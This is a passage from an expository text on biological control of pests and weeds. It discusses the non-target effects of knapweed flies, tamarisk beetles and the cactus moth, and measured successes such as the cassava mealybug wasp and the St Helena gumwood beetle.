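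All the mice contributed to these losses, including those that would have lived there without the flies. The comparison with the sprayed halves is a better test of how much the flies contributed, but its result is less clear. Spraying reduced the mice's effect on surviving balsamroot seedlings when the researchers analysed that species alone (P = 0.05), but made no significant difference when they analysed both species together (P = 0.49). The herbicide also killed balsamroot seedlings directly, so few survived on the sprayed ground even where mice could not reach them. The experiment shows that mice can prevent almost all new balsamroot plants from establishing and that they take more seed where they are more numerous, but how much balsamroot was lost because of the flies remains uncertain.

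### Has the effect faded?

The flies depend on knapweed, so their effect on mice and native plants should fade if the weed declines. Pearson and Callaway accepted this point, and later surveys suggest that the weed has declined in many places. Montana State University's Western Agricultural Research Center reports that knapweed has fallen to very low levels throughout the Bitterroot Valley, and credits seven introduced insects. Where the two gall flies occur with a moth and two weevils that also attack the seed heads, the five insects reduce seed production by about 94 percent. A root weevil, *Cyphocleonus achates*, kills mature plants.

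The gall flies may therefore have helped control knapweed after a long delay. Knapweed plants live for several years and leave many seeds in the soil, so a seed shortage takes a long time to thin a stand. Entomologists found an average of 281 seeds per square metre of soil at four Montana sites where knapweed was still dense and 19 at four sites where it had declined. The count was 4,218 in central Montana, where the insects had arrived more recently.

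Studies from British Columbia support the same conclusion. *Impact of biological control on two knapweed species in British Columbia* reports a 2010 resurvey of 19 sites with older records. Spotted knapweed had declined at three of four sites, and diffuse knapweed, a close relative, at 14 of 15. After considering other explanations, the researchers concluded that the insects were the main cause. *30 years of biological control of invasive spotted knapweed in British Columbia* reports an average long-term decline across more than 20 sites, although dense patches remain.

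Other evidence is less favourable to the insects. On Pearson and Fletcher's unsprayed plots, knapweed cover fell from 57 to about 20 percent between 1999 and 2001, a decline they attributed to drought. In a four-year grazing trial, insects alone did not stop new knapweed plants from replacing the old ones, but insects and sheep together did. Seastedt and Knochel note in *A 20-year evaluation of successes with biological control of spotted knapweed* (2021) that earlier assessments of the insects ranged from effective to harmful.

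All these surveys counted plants, not mice. Where knapweed has become scarce, mice have probably returned to roughly their former numbers, as they did on the sprayed plots. Even so, the unintended effect would have lasted for decades, and the remaining dense patches can still feed mice.

### The seed fly on bitou bush

Bitou bush, a South African shrub, has invaded coastal dunes in Australia. Practitioners released the seed fly *Mesoclanis polana* against it in the 1990s. Like the gall flies, this insect is highly specialised and became abundant but did little to reduce the weed.

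In *Apparent competition can compromise the safety of highly specific biocontrol agents* (2008), Carvalheiro, Buckley, Ventim and two colleagues mapped 17 local food webs of plants, seed-eating insects and their parasitoids. Some natural enemies of a fly introduced for biological control also attacked insects in the seeds of native plants. Where the fly was more abundant, there were fewer species and individuals of native seed-eaters and parasitoids, with up to 11 species missing locally.

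The researchers considered apparent competition the most likely cause. They proposed that parasitoids that bred in the introduced fly became numerous enough to reduce native insects, including some that supported other parasitoids. They compared places rather than removing the fly, so their study is weaker evidence of cause than the mouse experiment. Dense bitou bush could itself reduce native insects by crowding out the plants they eat. The explanation is plausible because the fly and the native insects share enemies, and removing the fly while leaving the shrub would test it directly.

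### The tamarisk beetle and the willow flycatcher

The southwestern willow flycatcher faces the opposite problem, because the agent against tamarisk was effective. Tamarisk, also called saltcedar, is a group of Eurasian shrubs that line many rivers in the American Southwest. The flycatcher is a small songbird that nests in dense thickets beside water, and the US government listed it as endangered in 1995. Because dams, water extraction and grazing had removed much of the native willow, many of the birds nested in tamarisk. Studies in Arizona found that those birds were about as healthy as birds nesting in native trees.

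The government knew about this risk before the releases. As a precaution, it agreed to release leaf beetles of the genus *Diorhabda* more than 200 miles from known nesting areas. Scientists also expected day length to protect the birds. The beetles become dormant as the days shorten in late summer. Summer days are shorter in the south, so beetles from central Asia were likely to become dormant too early there and starve before spring.

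Open releases began in 2001. The beetles multiplied and stripped the leaves from tamarisk along whole stretches of river. In 2006 local officials brought some beetles to St George, in south-western Utah, close to nesting flycatchers. Southern beetle populations also evolved to stay active on shorter days, so day length protected the birds less and less. The beetles have since spread down the Virgin and Colorado rivers.

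In June 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ended its release programme and stopped issuing permits to move the beetles between states. These measures did not remove the beetles already breeding in the wild.

Defoliation in early or midsummer leaves a nest without shade or cover while it holds eggs or chicks. Suckling and Sforza, who reviewed literature up to May 2012, treated this harm as hypothetical, but biologists monitoring the nests near St George recorded failures in defoliated tamarisk. More of the birds there later nested in willow, and the small population survived. Further down the Virgin River, however, where there was less willow, a satellite model by the US Geological Survey indicated that most of the suitable nesting habitat disappeared in the years after the beetles arrived.

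Although these observations cover few birds and other animals also destroy nests, they make it likely that the beetles harm flycatchers where tamarisk is the main cover and willow does not replace it. Willow may not return by itself, because dams have reduced the floods that its seedlings need, and the soil is often dry or salty. In 2017 a federal court ruled that the Department of Agriculture had not done enough to conserve the bird after the releases. Later that year the Fish and Wildlife Service declined to remove the flycatcher from the endangered list. Protecting it now depends mainly on planting willow and restoring water to the riverbanks.

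### Does an effective specialist make itself safe?

In 1985 the ecologist William Murdoch and his colleagues described two ideal types of natural enemy. The "search-and-destroy" specialist becomes scarce once it has reduced the pest, while the "lying-in-wait" generalist lives on other prey until the pest returns. Later ecologists inferred that a more effective specialist should also be safer for non-target species, but that a more effective generalist should be less safe.

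A standard model of a consumer and its food makes this more exact:

dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K) − aRN

dN/dt = N(eaR − m)

Here R is the amount of the target and N is the number of agents. The target grows at rate r and would level off at K without the agent. The attack rate is a, each unit of food produces e new agents, and agents die at rate m. If x is the share of the target that remains when both populations settle, x = R/K, the number of agents is:

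N = (erK/m) · x(1 − x)

Among agents that differ only in attack rate, the one that reduces the target by half is the most abundant. An agent that reduces the target by 95 percent is 19 percent as abundant, so it provides much less food for predators. A moderately effective agent may therefore pose the greatest risk to the food web.

This model assumes that every attack slows the target's growth, so it predicts few agents where the target is hardly reduced. It fails for the knapweed flies, which multiplied while the weed stayed dense because they ate seed that the plant did not need to maintain its numbers. In 2001 the ecologists Robert Holt and Michael Hochberg used a model to show that such an agent can support more predators and so harm other species. Pearson and Callaway argued in 2003 that how strongly an agent suppresses its host matters at least as much as how specialised it is. They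 also thought that these indirect effects could be more harmful than direct attacks on native species. Few agents have been studied in the field in enough detail to test that claim.

The tamarisk beetle is another kind of exception. It endangers the flycatcher because it is effective, so a better agent would do more harm unless native cover returned in time. The model also describes only the numbers at which the two populations finally settle, but a target can take years to decline, and the agent may be very abundant during that time. Effectiveness therefore limits the risk that an agent will go on feeding predators, but it does not protect a species that depends on the target.

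### Why researchers rarely test these effects before release

To predict an effect on mice, researchers would need to know how abundant the agent will become, which animals will eat it, and whether the extra food will increase those animals' numbers. A host-specificity test cannot show any of this. They cannot release the agent outdoors to find out, because it might then establish. The effect may also depend on weather, as it did with the gall flies, or take years to appear.

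Evidence from past releases is also limited. Suckling and Sforza tried to rate indirect effects separately, but they found less information than for direct effects, and the evidence for most cases was weak. The indirect effect they found reported most often was one weed replacing another. Carvalheiro and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the indirect effects of weed control agents were not commonly assessed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, still present protecting local food webs as part of a proposed framework for biological control.

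Researchers can answer some of these questions without releasing an agent. They can remove a weed's seeds by hand for several years to see whether its stands become thinner. They can also survey the natural enemies of similar native insects. In New Zealand, Quentin Paynter and his colleagues found that weed agents tended to acquire more parasitoids where a native insect fed in a similar way on the same plant. Researchers can use such studies to identify an agent that is likely to become abundant and feed local enemies without controlling its target weed, but not to predict how much a mouse or parasitoid population will grow.

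## The cactus moth in Australia, the Caribbean and North America

The cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, comes from Argentina and neighbouring countries. Its larvae eat prickly pears, the flat-padded cacti of the genus *Opuntia*. People in Queensland built a memorial hall to the moth, while governments in the United States and Mexico have spent years trying to keep it away from their native cacti. These different reactions to the same species show how much a biological control agent's effects depend on the place, although the comparison is imperfect because the climate, the cactus species and the number of moths released also differed.

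A female glues her eggs together into a stick that resembles a cactus spine. The larvae bore into a pad, hollow it out together and then move to the next one. Bacteria and fungi often enter through the wounds and rot the plant.

### Australia

British colonists brought prickly pears to Australia in 1788, along with cochineal insects, which feed on the cacti and yield a red dye. The dye business failed, but settlers later planted more prickly pears as hedges and drought feed for cattle. By 1925, according to Canal 26's *Australia llevó 3.000 huevos de una polilla argentina desde Entre Ríos* (2026), the cacti had invaded about 24.3 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales, an area the size of the United Kingdom. Farmers burned, cut and poisoned them without success. Queensland offered a £5,000 reward for an effective method in 1901 and doubled it in 1907, but Hindustan Times' *In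 1788, prickly pear from the Americas was brought to Australia* reports that nobody claimed it.

In 1920 the federal government and the two states set up a board to look for natural enemies. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group, reports that the search covered 15 countries. The board imported 52 insect species, checked whether they would attack native or commercially important plants, and released 12.

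Early attempts to breed the cactus moth failed. In January 1925 the entomologist Alan Dodd collected larvae near Concordia, in Argentina, and in March he shipped 3,000 eggs in cages stocked with cactus. Canal 26 reports that about 2,750 larvae survived the ten-week voyage to Brisbane. Staff obtained 527 females from these larvae, and the females laid 100,605 eggs. A later generation produced more than 2.5 million. Releases began in 1926. Workers pinned eggs to the plants, and at the programme's peak one field station sent out 14 million eggs a day.

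Some cactus stands covering hundreds of hectares had collapsed by 1928. By 1933 the cacti had disappeared from about 80 percent of the infested land in Queensland and 50 to 60 percent in New South Wales. *Cactus moth*, a University of Florida guide, reports that Queensland farmers recovered 16 million acres (about 6.5 million hectares) of badly infested land. The whole programme cost about £240,000, and one estimate valued the recovered land at £10 million.

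The moth specialises in cacti but eats many species of prickly pear. This wide diet posed little danger in Australia, which has no native cacti. Suckling and Sforza mention that larvae fed on melons and tomatoes after cactus populations collapsed, but this was local and brief. Tests on Australian plants were therefore a sound guide to the moth's safety in Australia, but they gave no information about its safety in Mexico or the United States, where dozens of prickly pear species are native.

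### How much credit belongs to the moth

The moth may have received too much credit for controlling Australia's prickly pears, because the Australian board also released cochineal insects that attack them. In *Biocontrol of a prickly pear cactus in South Africa*, Hoffmann, Moran and colleagues (2021) tested the two agents' effects on *Opuntia stricta*, one of the main Australian pests. They counted cactus pads and fruit at four sites in Kruger National Park from 1992 to 2013. While the moth was the only agent, the counts stayed level at two sites and rose every year at the other two. Within five years of a cochineal insect's release, the counts had fallen substantially at all four sites, and they have remained very low.

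Both insects in the park descended from Australian stock. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that cochineal was the key agent in Australia too, and that almost all accounts have wrongly credited the moth.

The study is good evidence that the moth was a weak control agent in Kruger, but it is less conclusive about Queensland. Staff introduced the moth to the park with only 60 egg sticks, whereas Australian workers spread billions of eggs across the whole infested area. Ants, rodents and baboons eat the moth in South Africa, while in Australia it had few enemies. The Australian board had imported cochineal in 1921, and by 1929 officials credited it with half the control of the cactus, but the sudden collapse of large stands followed the moth releases. The moth may have destroyed the stands quickly, while cochineal did more to keep them from growing back. Nobody ran an experiment in Australia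 that could separate the two effects.

### A release against native cacti

In 1957, officials on the Caribbean island of Nevis released about 5,200 eggs and young larvae of the moth. The target plants were native, unlike those in Australia. According to Bloem et al. (2007), prickly pears were replacing grass on overgrazed land, and ranchers regarded them as weeds. The University of Florida guide describes the resulting control as "rapid and spectacular". The moth spread to St Kitts, and people took it to Antigua and Montserrat in 1960 and to Grand Cayman in 1970. It attacked both the cacti that ranchers wanted to remove and native cacti that nobody considered weeds.

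Pemberton and Liu surveyed Nevis and St. Kitts fifty years after the moth's release and found no extinctions (*Control and persistence of native Opuntia on Nevis and St. Kitts*, 2007). Suckling and Sforza rated the moth's effect there as major on two native species and moderate on *Opuntia triacantha*, the most important original target.

The survey eases concern about extinction, because half a century is long enough for a steadily declining species to disappear from a small island. It is less informative about how many cacti the islands lost, since hardly anyone had published counts from before the release. A rancher who wanted fewer prickly pears would call their decline on the islands effective control, while a conservationist would call it the loss of a native plant.

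### Florida and the semaphore cactus

The moth reached Cuba by 1988 and the Florida Keys by 1989. Nobody knows how it crossed to Florida. Pemberton and Liu think it could have spread naturally or arrived on infested nursery plants, and inspectors in Miami had found the moth in imported cacti. Inspections can reduce the risk from imported plants, but they cannot stop moths from flying or drifting on the wind between islands.

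The rarest cactus in the moth's path was the critically endangered semaphore cactus of the Florida Keys, which survives in only a few places. More common cacti nearby add to the danger because they can support the moth even when the semaphore cactus is too scarce to do so. Trial plantings suggest that the semaphore cactus is safest in shade and away from infested *Opuntia stricta*.

More common species have suffered too. Since the moth arrived in the south-eastern United States, researchers there have recorded more deaths, smaller plants and less reproduction in *Opuntia stricta* and *Opuntia humifusa*. The effect on most other North American species is still uncertain. Suckling and Sforza cite host tests that indicate a major or massive risk to several species but suggest that others can resist the moth.

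UT Austin's *Invasive cactus moth likely to spread and destroy native prickly pear* describes experiments in which the larvae ate all four types of prickly pear offered, and neither the plants' nutritional value nor their defences made much difference. These results concern the moth's fundamental host range and don't show how much damage it will do in the field.

### Attempts to eradicate it

The best-developed method of eradication uses sterile moths. Staff rear large numbers of the insect, irradiate them and release them so that wild females waste their matings. Suppose that a wild population multiplies by R each generation and that sterile males outnumber fertile ones by s to 1. If females choose at random, only 1 in (1 + s) matings is fertile, and the population instead multiplies by

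R / (1 + s)

The moth population shrinks only if s, the number of sterile males per fertile male, is greater than R − 1, where R is the factor by which the population would otherwise grow each generation. A population that would grow fivefold therefore needs more than four sterile males for every fertile one, and a higher ratio if irradiated males compete poorly for mates. Staff must maintain this ratio for several generations. Fertile females that arrive from outside can reverse the decline.

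These conditions are easiest to meet on a small island. Mexico eradicated outbreaks on Isla Mujeres and Isla Contoy, off the Yucatán Peninsula, by releasing sterile moths and removing infested cacti. Both outbreaks were small, and the sea reduced the chance of reinvasion.

On the mainland the moth kept spreading, north to the Carolinas and west along the Gulf of Mexico. The US Department of Agriculture released sterile moths on Dauphin Island, Alabama, then the western edge of the moth's known range. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the department had expected the moth to reach Texas that year, but the advance had slowed. The moth then appeared in Louisiana, where the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service proposed to eradicate it from 11 parishes, the state's equivalent of counties. Greenhouse Management's *Cactus moth quarantine permanently expanded to all of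 Louisiana* reports that in 2010 the agency extended its restrictions on moving cacti to the whole state.

The Mexican government also paid for the removal of cacti in the United States. The ecologist Robert Plowes thinks this was probably the first time Mexico had funded such an effort by the US government, according to Marfa Public Radio's *An invasive bug could wipe out Texas cactuses*. The removal did not stop the moth, but Plowes says it gave researchers more time.

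The moth was first seen in Texas in 2017, ten years later than the USDA had predicted. Control work and the wide stretches of unsuitable habitat around the Mississippi may each explain some of the delay. *Cactoblastis cactorum Berg 1885 (Cactus moth)*, an entry in a Texas database of invasive species, reports that the USDA removed prickly pear patches in several coastal counties in summer 2018. That November, researchers found the moth further down the coast.

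### Texas in 2025 and 2026

By December 2024 the moth occupied 7.3 million acres (about 3 million hectares) of Texas, up from 2.7 million a year earlier. These figures come from Elmer's (2025) interview with the ecologist Colin Morrison, *Prickly Pear Cactus Moth Invasion Expands in Texas*. They cover the region where researchers found the moth, not the area of cactus it destroyed. Morrison's group recorded at least four generations a year in Texas, compared with two in Australia.

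The moth spread by as much as 48 kilometres a year soon after it arrived in Texas, but the advance of its south-western edge slowed to an average of about 7.5 kilometres a year between 2020 and 2023. A severe freeze in 2021 killed many larvae and much of the cactus they ate, and drought followed. Parasitoids of native cactus moths may also attack the introduced moth. If they do, it could increase their numbers and so harm the native moths, much as the bitou bush fly appeared to harm native seed-eaters in Australia.

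Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the weak results in Kruger may be a reason to worry less about the southern United States. Native cacti have long survived on Nevis, which gives some support to this view, at least for common species. But rare species are more easily wiped out, and a cactus can lose much of its value to wildlife without dying out. Morrison told Elmer that the larvae break large plants into scattered small ones that give quail and other animals poor cover. Texas ranchers also dislike these fragments, so the moth can make the prickly pear more of a nuisance to them.

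The moth threatens prickly pear growers in Mexico, whose 2022 harvest was worth more than 200 million US dollars. Hindustan Times, citing the National Museum of Australia, reports that the moth has already begun destroying this crop. In 2025, however, Morrison still described the moth as a threat to growers, which fits better with the eradication of the island outbreaks and the moth's known range in Texas.

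US researchers now want to release *Apanteles opuntiarum*, an Argentine parasitoid wasp that attacks the moth. Elmer reported in March 2025 that the first Texas releases were due later that year. In November 2026, Canal 26 reported that Florida authorities were still studying ways to contain the moth.

The wasp needs careful testing because North America has native cactus moths that live in much the same way as the invader. Texas Connect, a University of Texas publication, notes that researchers must establish whether the wasp is host-specific. Suckling and Sforza also point out that an enemy of the cactus moth could weaken the control of prickly pear in Australia if it spread there.

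### Does the moth count as a harmful agent?

Reviewers disagree about whether to count the moth as a harmful release. Of 512 agents, Suckling and Sforza list four insects, including the moth, that had significant effects on non-target plants. They note that two of the four, the moth and a thistle weevil, were not deliberately introduced to the places they harmed most.

In *How SafIs Weed Biological Control?*, Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) reviewed 457 weed control agents and named only two, both thistle weevils, that could reduce non-target plant populations. They discuss the cactus moth separately because nobody released it in the United States. Including it would raise the share of agents that could cause such declines from 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

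American regulators never approved the moth, so it makes sense to leave it out when judging whether they approved bad agents. Leaving it out makes less sense when estimating what a release can lead to, because the Florida population almost certainly descends from the one released on Nevis. It also leaves out the damage on the Caribbean islands, where the release was deliberate and Suckling and Sforza rated some of the damage as major. Whether that damage was a non-target effect depends on which native cacti the islanders meant to suppress.

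Hinz and colleagues write that the moth should never have been introduced to the Caribbean, because its spread to the United States was foreseeable and because using foreign insects against native plants is now considered unwise. Anyone looking at a map in 1957 could have seen a chain of islands with native prickly pears leading towards the mainland, though nobody could have known that the moth would take 32 years to reach Florida.

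Other agents have crossed borders too. Of the 457 agents that Hinz and colleagues reviewed, 67 spread naturally or by accident to countries that had not released them. Fourteen of the 67 attacked non-target plants in their new countries, and six of those had no record of such attacks where they were first released. These counts include slight or brief feeding, so the six species did not necessarily cause damage like the moth's. Still, a clean record in the country that first released an agent is incomplete evidence of its safety, and test lists should include plants from places the agent could reach later.

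## Successful programs and how their benefits were measured

Practitioners judge a release by what happens to the pest, since an agent can survive for decades without reducing it. They usually measure success by how much other control people still need. In the main worldwide database of insects released against insect pests, control is complete if people need no other method, and substantial if they need one only occasionally or in small areas. Partial control falls short of substantial control. *Classical biological control for the protection of natural ecosystems* (Van Driesche, Carruthers and colleagues, 2010) used slightly different definitions, in which complete control meant that the pest was generally no longer important, and partial control meant that the agent worked in some areas but not others.

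Ratings of a programme's success are judgements, often by people who worked on it, so counts of the pest are better evidence. Researchers can measure the pest's decline with the same methods they use to detect non-target harm: before-and-after counts, comparison sites, and exclusion cages that keep the pest's natural enemies out. To give the result a monetary value, economists must also estimate what would have happened without the release.

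### Cottony cushion scale and the vedalia beetle

Cottony cushion scale is an Australian sap-sucking insect that reached California in the 1860s and was killing orange trees by the 1880s. In 1888 the US Department of Agriculture sent the entomologist Albert Koebele to Australia to look for the insect's natural enemies. That winter he shipped home 129 vedalia beetles (*Rodolia cardinalis*), which are small red and black ladybirds. A colleague in Los Angeles put them on an infested orange tree inside a tent and opened the tent once they had bred. By June 1889 growers had received more than 10,000 of their descendants, and within months the scale had almost disappeared from the region's orchards. Orange shipments from Los Angeles County rose from 700 to 2,000 railway wagons in a year.

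Shipments also depend on weather and on how many young trees start to bear fruit, so they are a poor measure of the beetle's effect. The speed of the scale's collapse after the beetles arrived is better evidence, although nobody kept orchards without beetles for comparison. Koebele had also sent a parasitic fly, which later provided much of the control near the coast.

The best evidence that natural enemies were controlling the scale came from accidental insecticide damage to those enemies. In the late 1940s, citrus growers in California's San Joaquin Valley began spraying DDT against other pests. The spray killed the beetles, and the scale returned in damaging numbers. When growers changed their spraying and brought beetles back, the outbreaks subsided. Newer insecticides that disrupt insect development caused similar outbreaks in the 1990s. These episodes resembled a valley-wide exclusion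 experiment, although the sprays could also have killed other enemies of the scale. They show that control can fail after half a century if insecticides kill the agent.

Nobody had tested the vedalia beetle's diet before its release in California, but it turned out to eat little besides the cottony cushion scale and its close relatives. A century later, people in the Galápagos Islands were much more careful about introducing the beetle. The scale had reached the islands by 1982, and UC Riverside lists it among the six most damaging invasive insects there. It attacks more than 200 plant species worldwide, and dense populations especially threaten native plants with small ranges.

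Nobody had considered classical biological control in the Galápagos before this project, according to the Charles Darwin Foundation's *A silent hero*. To control an introduced scale insect, staff brought 96 beetles from Australia to a purpose-built quarantine unit and tested whether they would harm native insects. The researchers also considered native animals that might eat the beetles. Releases began in 2002, when the scale had been on the islands for 20 years and had already harmed native plants. Later surveys found much less scale on most of the native plants checked, although it remained a problem in some places.

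### Cassava mealybug in Africa

Cassava is a starchy root crop that feeds much of tropical Africa. The cassava mealybug, a sap-sucking insect from South America, appeared in Congo and what was then Zaire in the early 1970s and spread through almost the whole cassava belt. From 1981, the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) and its partners released a South American parasitoid wasp, *Anagyrus lopezi*, at about 150 sites in 20 countries, and it spread into other countries on its own. In *Biological control of the cassava mealybug in Africa*, Neuenschwander (2001) reports that the wasp established in 26 countries and reduced the mealybug satisfactorily in most farmers' fields.

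Zeddies, Schaab and colleagues (2001), in *Economics of biological control of cassava mealybug in Africa*, estimated what this was worth in 27 countries from 1974 to 2013. For each country, year and ecological zone they calculated

benefit = P × E × G × 0.3 × Y

Here P is the country's cassava production in tonnes, E is the share of it that the wasp had reached in that zone, and G is the share of the yield that the wasp saved. The factor 0.3 converts fresh roots to dry weight, and Y is the price per dry tonne. Every amount was then adjusted to 1994 values at 6 percent a year.

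Zeddies and colleagues assumed that the mealybug destroyed 80 percent of the crop in the year it arrived. Even without the wasp, the loss would fall within five years to 40 percent in savanna and highlands and 20 percent in rainforest, as farmers planted tolerant varieties and local ladybirds learned to eat the pest. The wasp would save nothing in its first year, but from its third year it would save 37 percent of the yield in savanna and 15 percent in rainforest. A savanna hectare producing 8 tonnes would therefore gain about 3 tonnes of fresh roots a year, or 0.9 tonnes dry, worth about 80 US dollars at 90 dollars a tonne.

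The price depends on how people would have responded to the missing cassava, so the researchers worked out four cases, each with costs of $47 million.

| What the wasp made possible | Benefit, billion US dollars | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| More cassava, at the world price of $90 a dry tonne | 9.4 | 199 |
| Less imported cassava, including transport inland | 20.2 | 430 |
| Less maize grown as a substitute | 8.0 | 170 |
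| Less maize imported as food aid | 14.0 | 297 |

None of these cases would have applied across the whole continent. Cassava sold within Africa cost more than the world price, and using African prices raises the first ratio to between 371 and 738. If the wasp had prevented only half of the loss, instead of about nine tenths, the first ratio would be 111.

The weakest part of this estimate is its account of what would have happened without the wasp. Zeddies and colleagues assumed that a savanna farmer would still have been losing 40 percent of the crop in 2013. Over 40 years, breeders might have produced more resistant cassava, and farmers might have switched to other crops. Zeddies and colleagues also held prices constant, although a shortage on that scale would have raised them. About half of the $9.4 billion was a forecast for the years after 1994.

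These objections could greatly reduce the ratio, but the benefits would still exceed the cost. The benefits up to 1994 alone come to nearly 100 times the programme's whole cost. The programme would have lost money only if the researchers had overstated the benefit by a factor of about 200. Richard Norgaard, who visited IITA as a consultant, had made an earlier estimate using rougher data. He assumed that the benefit would fade, yet his ratio was 149.

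Two of the four people who made the later estimate worked on the programme at IITA, which also supplied the cost figures. The other two were agricultural economists at a German university. The team did include costs that Norgaard had omitted, such as the donors' overheads, and stated its assumptions clearly enough for others to change them. Its figure for African governments' own spending, 100,000 dollars per country, was only a guess, but the estimated benefits exceed the costs by so much that even a tenfold error there would hardly matter.

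### The same wasp in Asia

The cassava mealybug reached Thailand in 2008. By the 2009 dry season it was in almost every field across at least 230,000 hectares, with hundreds of insects on a plant. The national yield fell from 22.7 to 18.6 tonnes per hectare, and the domestic price of cassava starch more than doubled. Thailand imported 500 wasps from Benin in 2009, bred them and began releasing them across the country in mid-2010, some of them from aeroplanes. Neighbouring countries then released the wasps too.

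Wyckhuys et al. (2018), in *Continental-scale suppression of an invasive pest by a host-specific parasitoid*, had evidence that the African study lacked, from an experiment in Rayong, Thailand. They grew two cassava varieties in full cages, in "sham" cages and without cages. The full cages had fine mesh that kept out all natural enemies. The sham cages had the same mesh but open sides, so enemies could get in while the plants had similar shade and shelter. In January 2015 the researchers put 10 adult mealybugs on the plants in each treatment, and harvested the roots that September.

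The table gives mealybug-days, the daily number of mealybugs on a plant summed over the whole trial. Ten mealybugs present for 30 days count as 300 mealybug-days.

| | Variety Rayong 72 | Variety Kasetsart 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mealybug-days, full cage | 48,318 | 28,125 |
| Mealybug-days, sham cage | 7,256 | 1,782 |
| Mealybug-days, no cage | 1,378 | 342 |
| Root yield in full cage, compared with sham cage | 75% lower | 71% lower |

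Natural enemies clearly protected the crop. Wyckhuys et al. estimated the gain at 5.3 to 10 tonnes per hectare, worth $200 to $704 at Thai farm prices. But the open-sided sham cages held about five times as many mealybugs as the open plots, so either the cages suited the pest or their openings did not let in enough enemies. The full cages excluded every enemy, not just the wasp, and the researchers did not measure how many mealybugs the wasp killed in the trial. They relied on other fieldwork to identify the wasp as the main enemy.

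The cage result is also a poor guide to the average field. At the height of the invasion, before the wasp could have had much effect, the average Thai yield fell by 4.1 tonnes per hectare, which is less than the gain in the cages. On African farms, the measured gain was 2.5 tonnes per hectare. The pest cannot leave the cages, and no farmer intervenes inside them. Multiplying the cage figures by Asia's 4 million hectares of cassava gives a benefit of 0.8 to 2.8 billion dollars a year, but this assumes an uncontrolled outbreak in every field. Wyckhuys et al. urged caution in extrapolating from the trial.

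The researchers also compared the mainland with Indonesia. On the mainland, the wasp was present in 97 percent of the infested fields they checked, and an infested shoot tip carried 14 mealybugs on average. In Indonesia, where people had released the wasp at only one site, it was present in 28 percent of infested fields, and an infested tip carried 43 mealybugs on average. This fits the cage result, although the islands differ from the mainland in climate and the mealybug reached them later.

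Repeated counts in southern Vietnam link the wasp more directly to mealybug declines. Over two years, populations in eight fields tended to fall whenever the wasp had parasitised more than about 47 percent of the mealybugs. The threshold ranged from 38 to 69 percent across fields.

Thai harvest records are weaker evidence than the fieldwork. Yields recovered in 2011 and 2012, and a statistical analysis of 51 provinces attributed the recovery to the wasp after allowing for rainfall and temperature. The analysis coded the wasp as absent up to 2010 and present afterwards. Anything else that improved in 2011 would have produced the same result, and Thai growers had also taken up insecticides in response to the mealybug.

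### The gumwood trees of St Helena

Some programmes protect wild species. One of the best documented is for the St Helena gumwood, a tree that grows wild only on St Helena, a small island in the South Atlantic. By the 1990s about 2,500 trees remained, in two stands. A South American scale insect, *Orthezia insignis*, was noticed on them in 1991, and by 1993 more than 100 trees were dead. Insecticide was not an option because the ground was steep and windy and the spray could have killed native insects.

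A Mexican ladybird, *Hyperaspis pantherina*, had a good reputation for controlling the scale insect *Orthezia insignis* in Hawaii and East Africa, though hardly anyone had measured its effect. Fowler's *The successful control of Orthezia insignis on St. Helena Island* describes quarantine tests of the beetle in Britain. Four females laid 657 eggs, more than 90 percent of them on adult scales. In nearly two years of rearing, the beetles laid only one egg where there was no trace of the scale. Hungry adult beetles attacked mealybugs, but every mealybug and scale insect recorded on St Helena had been introduced, and most were pests.

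Eighty beetles survived the six-day journey in May 1993. Staff bred from them and put about 50 females on infested branches that year, then released 5,000 beetles in February 1994. They counted the scales on 300 labelled branchlets, ten on each of 30 trees. The average fell from more than 400 scales per branchlet in September 1993 to fewer than 15 in February 1995. Nine of the 30 trees had died by June 1994, but only two more died in the following eight months. Across both stands, tree deaths levelled off at 12 percent. In July 1995 staff stopped rearing the beetle because they could no longer find enough scales on the island to feed it.

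Fowler concluded that the beetle probably saved the wild population from extinction, but acknowledged that the data were only correlative. Staff released the beetle in both stands, so neither could serve as a comparison. The forecast that all the trees would have died by 1995 comes from a curve fitted to four yearly counts, in which the number of dead trees grew about sixfold a year. Such growth always slows eventually, and a few resistant trees might have survived.

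Several observations nevertheless support his conclusion. Scale numbers fell consistently only while beetle numbers were rising. No other natural enemy seemed to be affecting the scale, and every labelled tree that was free of scale at the start became infested. The scale would still have had food as the gumwoods died, because it also lived on lantana, a common weed around the stands. In February 1995 the scale was still becoming abundant at another site on the island, so weather is an unlikely explanation for the collapse. Even if the forecast was too pessimistic, the beetle very probably prevented heavy losses.

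### How often releases succeed

These programmes are famous because they worked so well, and most introductions achieve far less. The next table gives worldwide totals for agents released against insect pests up to 2010 and against weeds up to 2012.

| | Insects released against insect pests | Agents released against weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 6,158 | 1,555 |
| Agent species | 2,384 | 468 |
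| Target species | 588 | 175 |
| Introductions that established | 2,007 (33%) | 982 (63%) |
| Introductions that gave good control | 620 (10%) | 225 (14%) |
| Target species controlled somewhere | 172 (29%) | 115 (66%) |

Seehausen et al. (2021) likewise give the success rate against insect pests as about 10 percent for introduced agents and 29 percent for target pests. If people try ten agents against a pest and one works, the success rate is 10 percent per introduction but 100 percent per pest. The first figure is the better starting point for someone about to release a particular insect, while the second is more useful to someone asking whether a pest is ever likely to be controlled.

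Successes are also concentrated on certain pests. The 620 successes involved only 172 pests, because once an agent works in one country, others import it. Introductions averaged about ten per insect pest. If they had been spread evenly and each had an independent 10 percent chance of working, about two thirds of the pests would have been controlled, but only 29 percent were. A widely cited 1992 summary put the number of insect pests under control at 421. That figure almost certainly counted a pest once for each place where a programme had succeeded, and apparently nobody challenged it in print for more than 20 years.

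The weed figures look better partly because the test is easier. A weed counts as controlled if at least one release, in any country, reduced the need for other control methods. An analysis of an older edition of the same catalogue put the share of weeds controlled at 39 percent. Results also vary by type of weed. All 25 targeted cactus species count as controlled, compared with 27 of 44 species in the daisy family, which includes the thistles.

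Van Driesche and colleagues found the opposite pattern in projects meant to protect nature, rating control as complete in 62 percent of 21 insect projects and 27 percent of 49 weed projects. They suggested that this is because plant-eating insects usually weaken a weed gradually, whereas predators and parasitoids kill their prey. Their stricter definition of success also lowers the figure for weeds, and nearly half the projects in both groups were still in progress. The 62 percent should not replace the worldwide figure of 10 percent, because it comes from only 21 projects and the worldwide figure counts introductions rather than projects.

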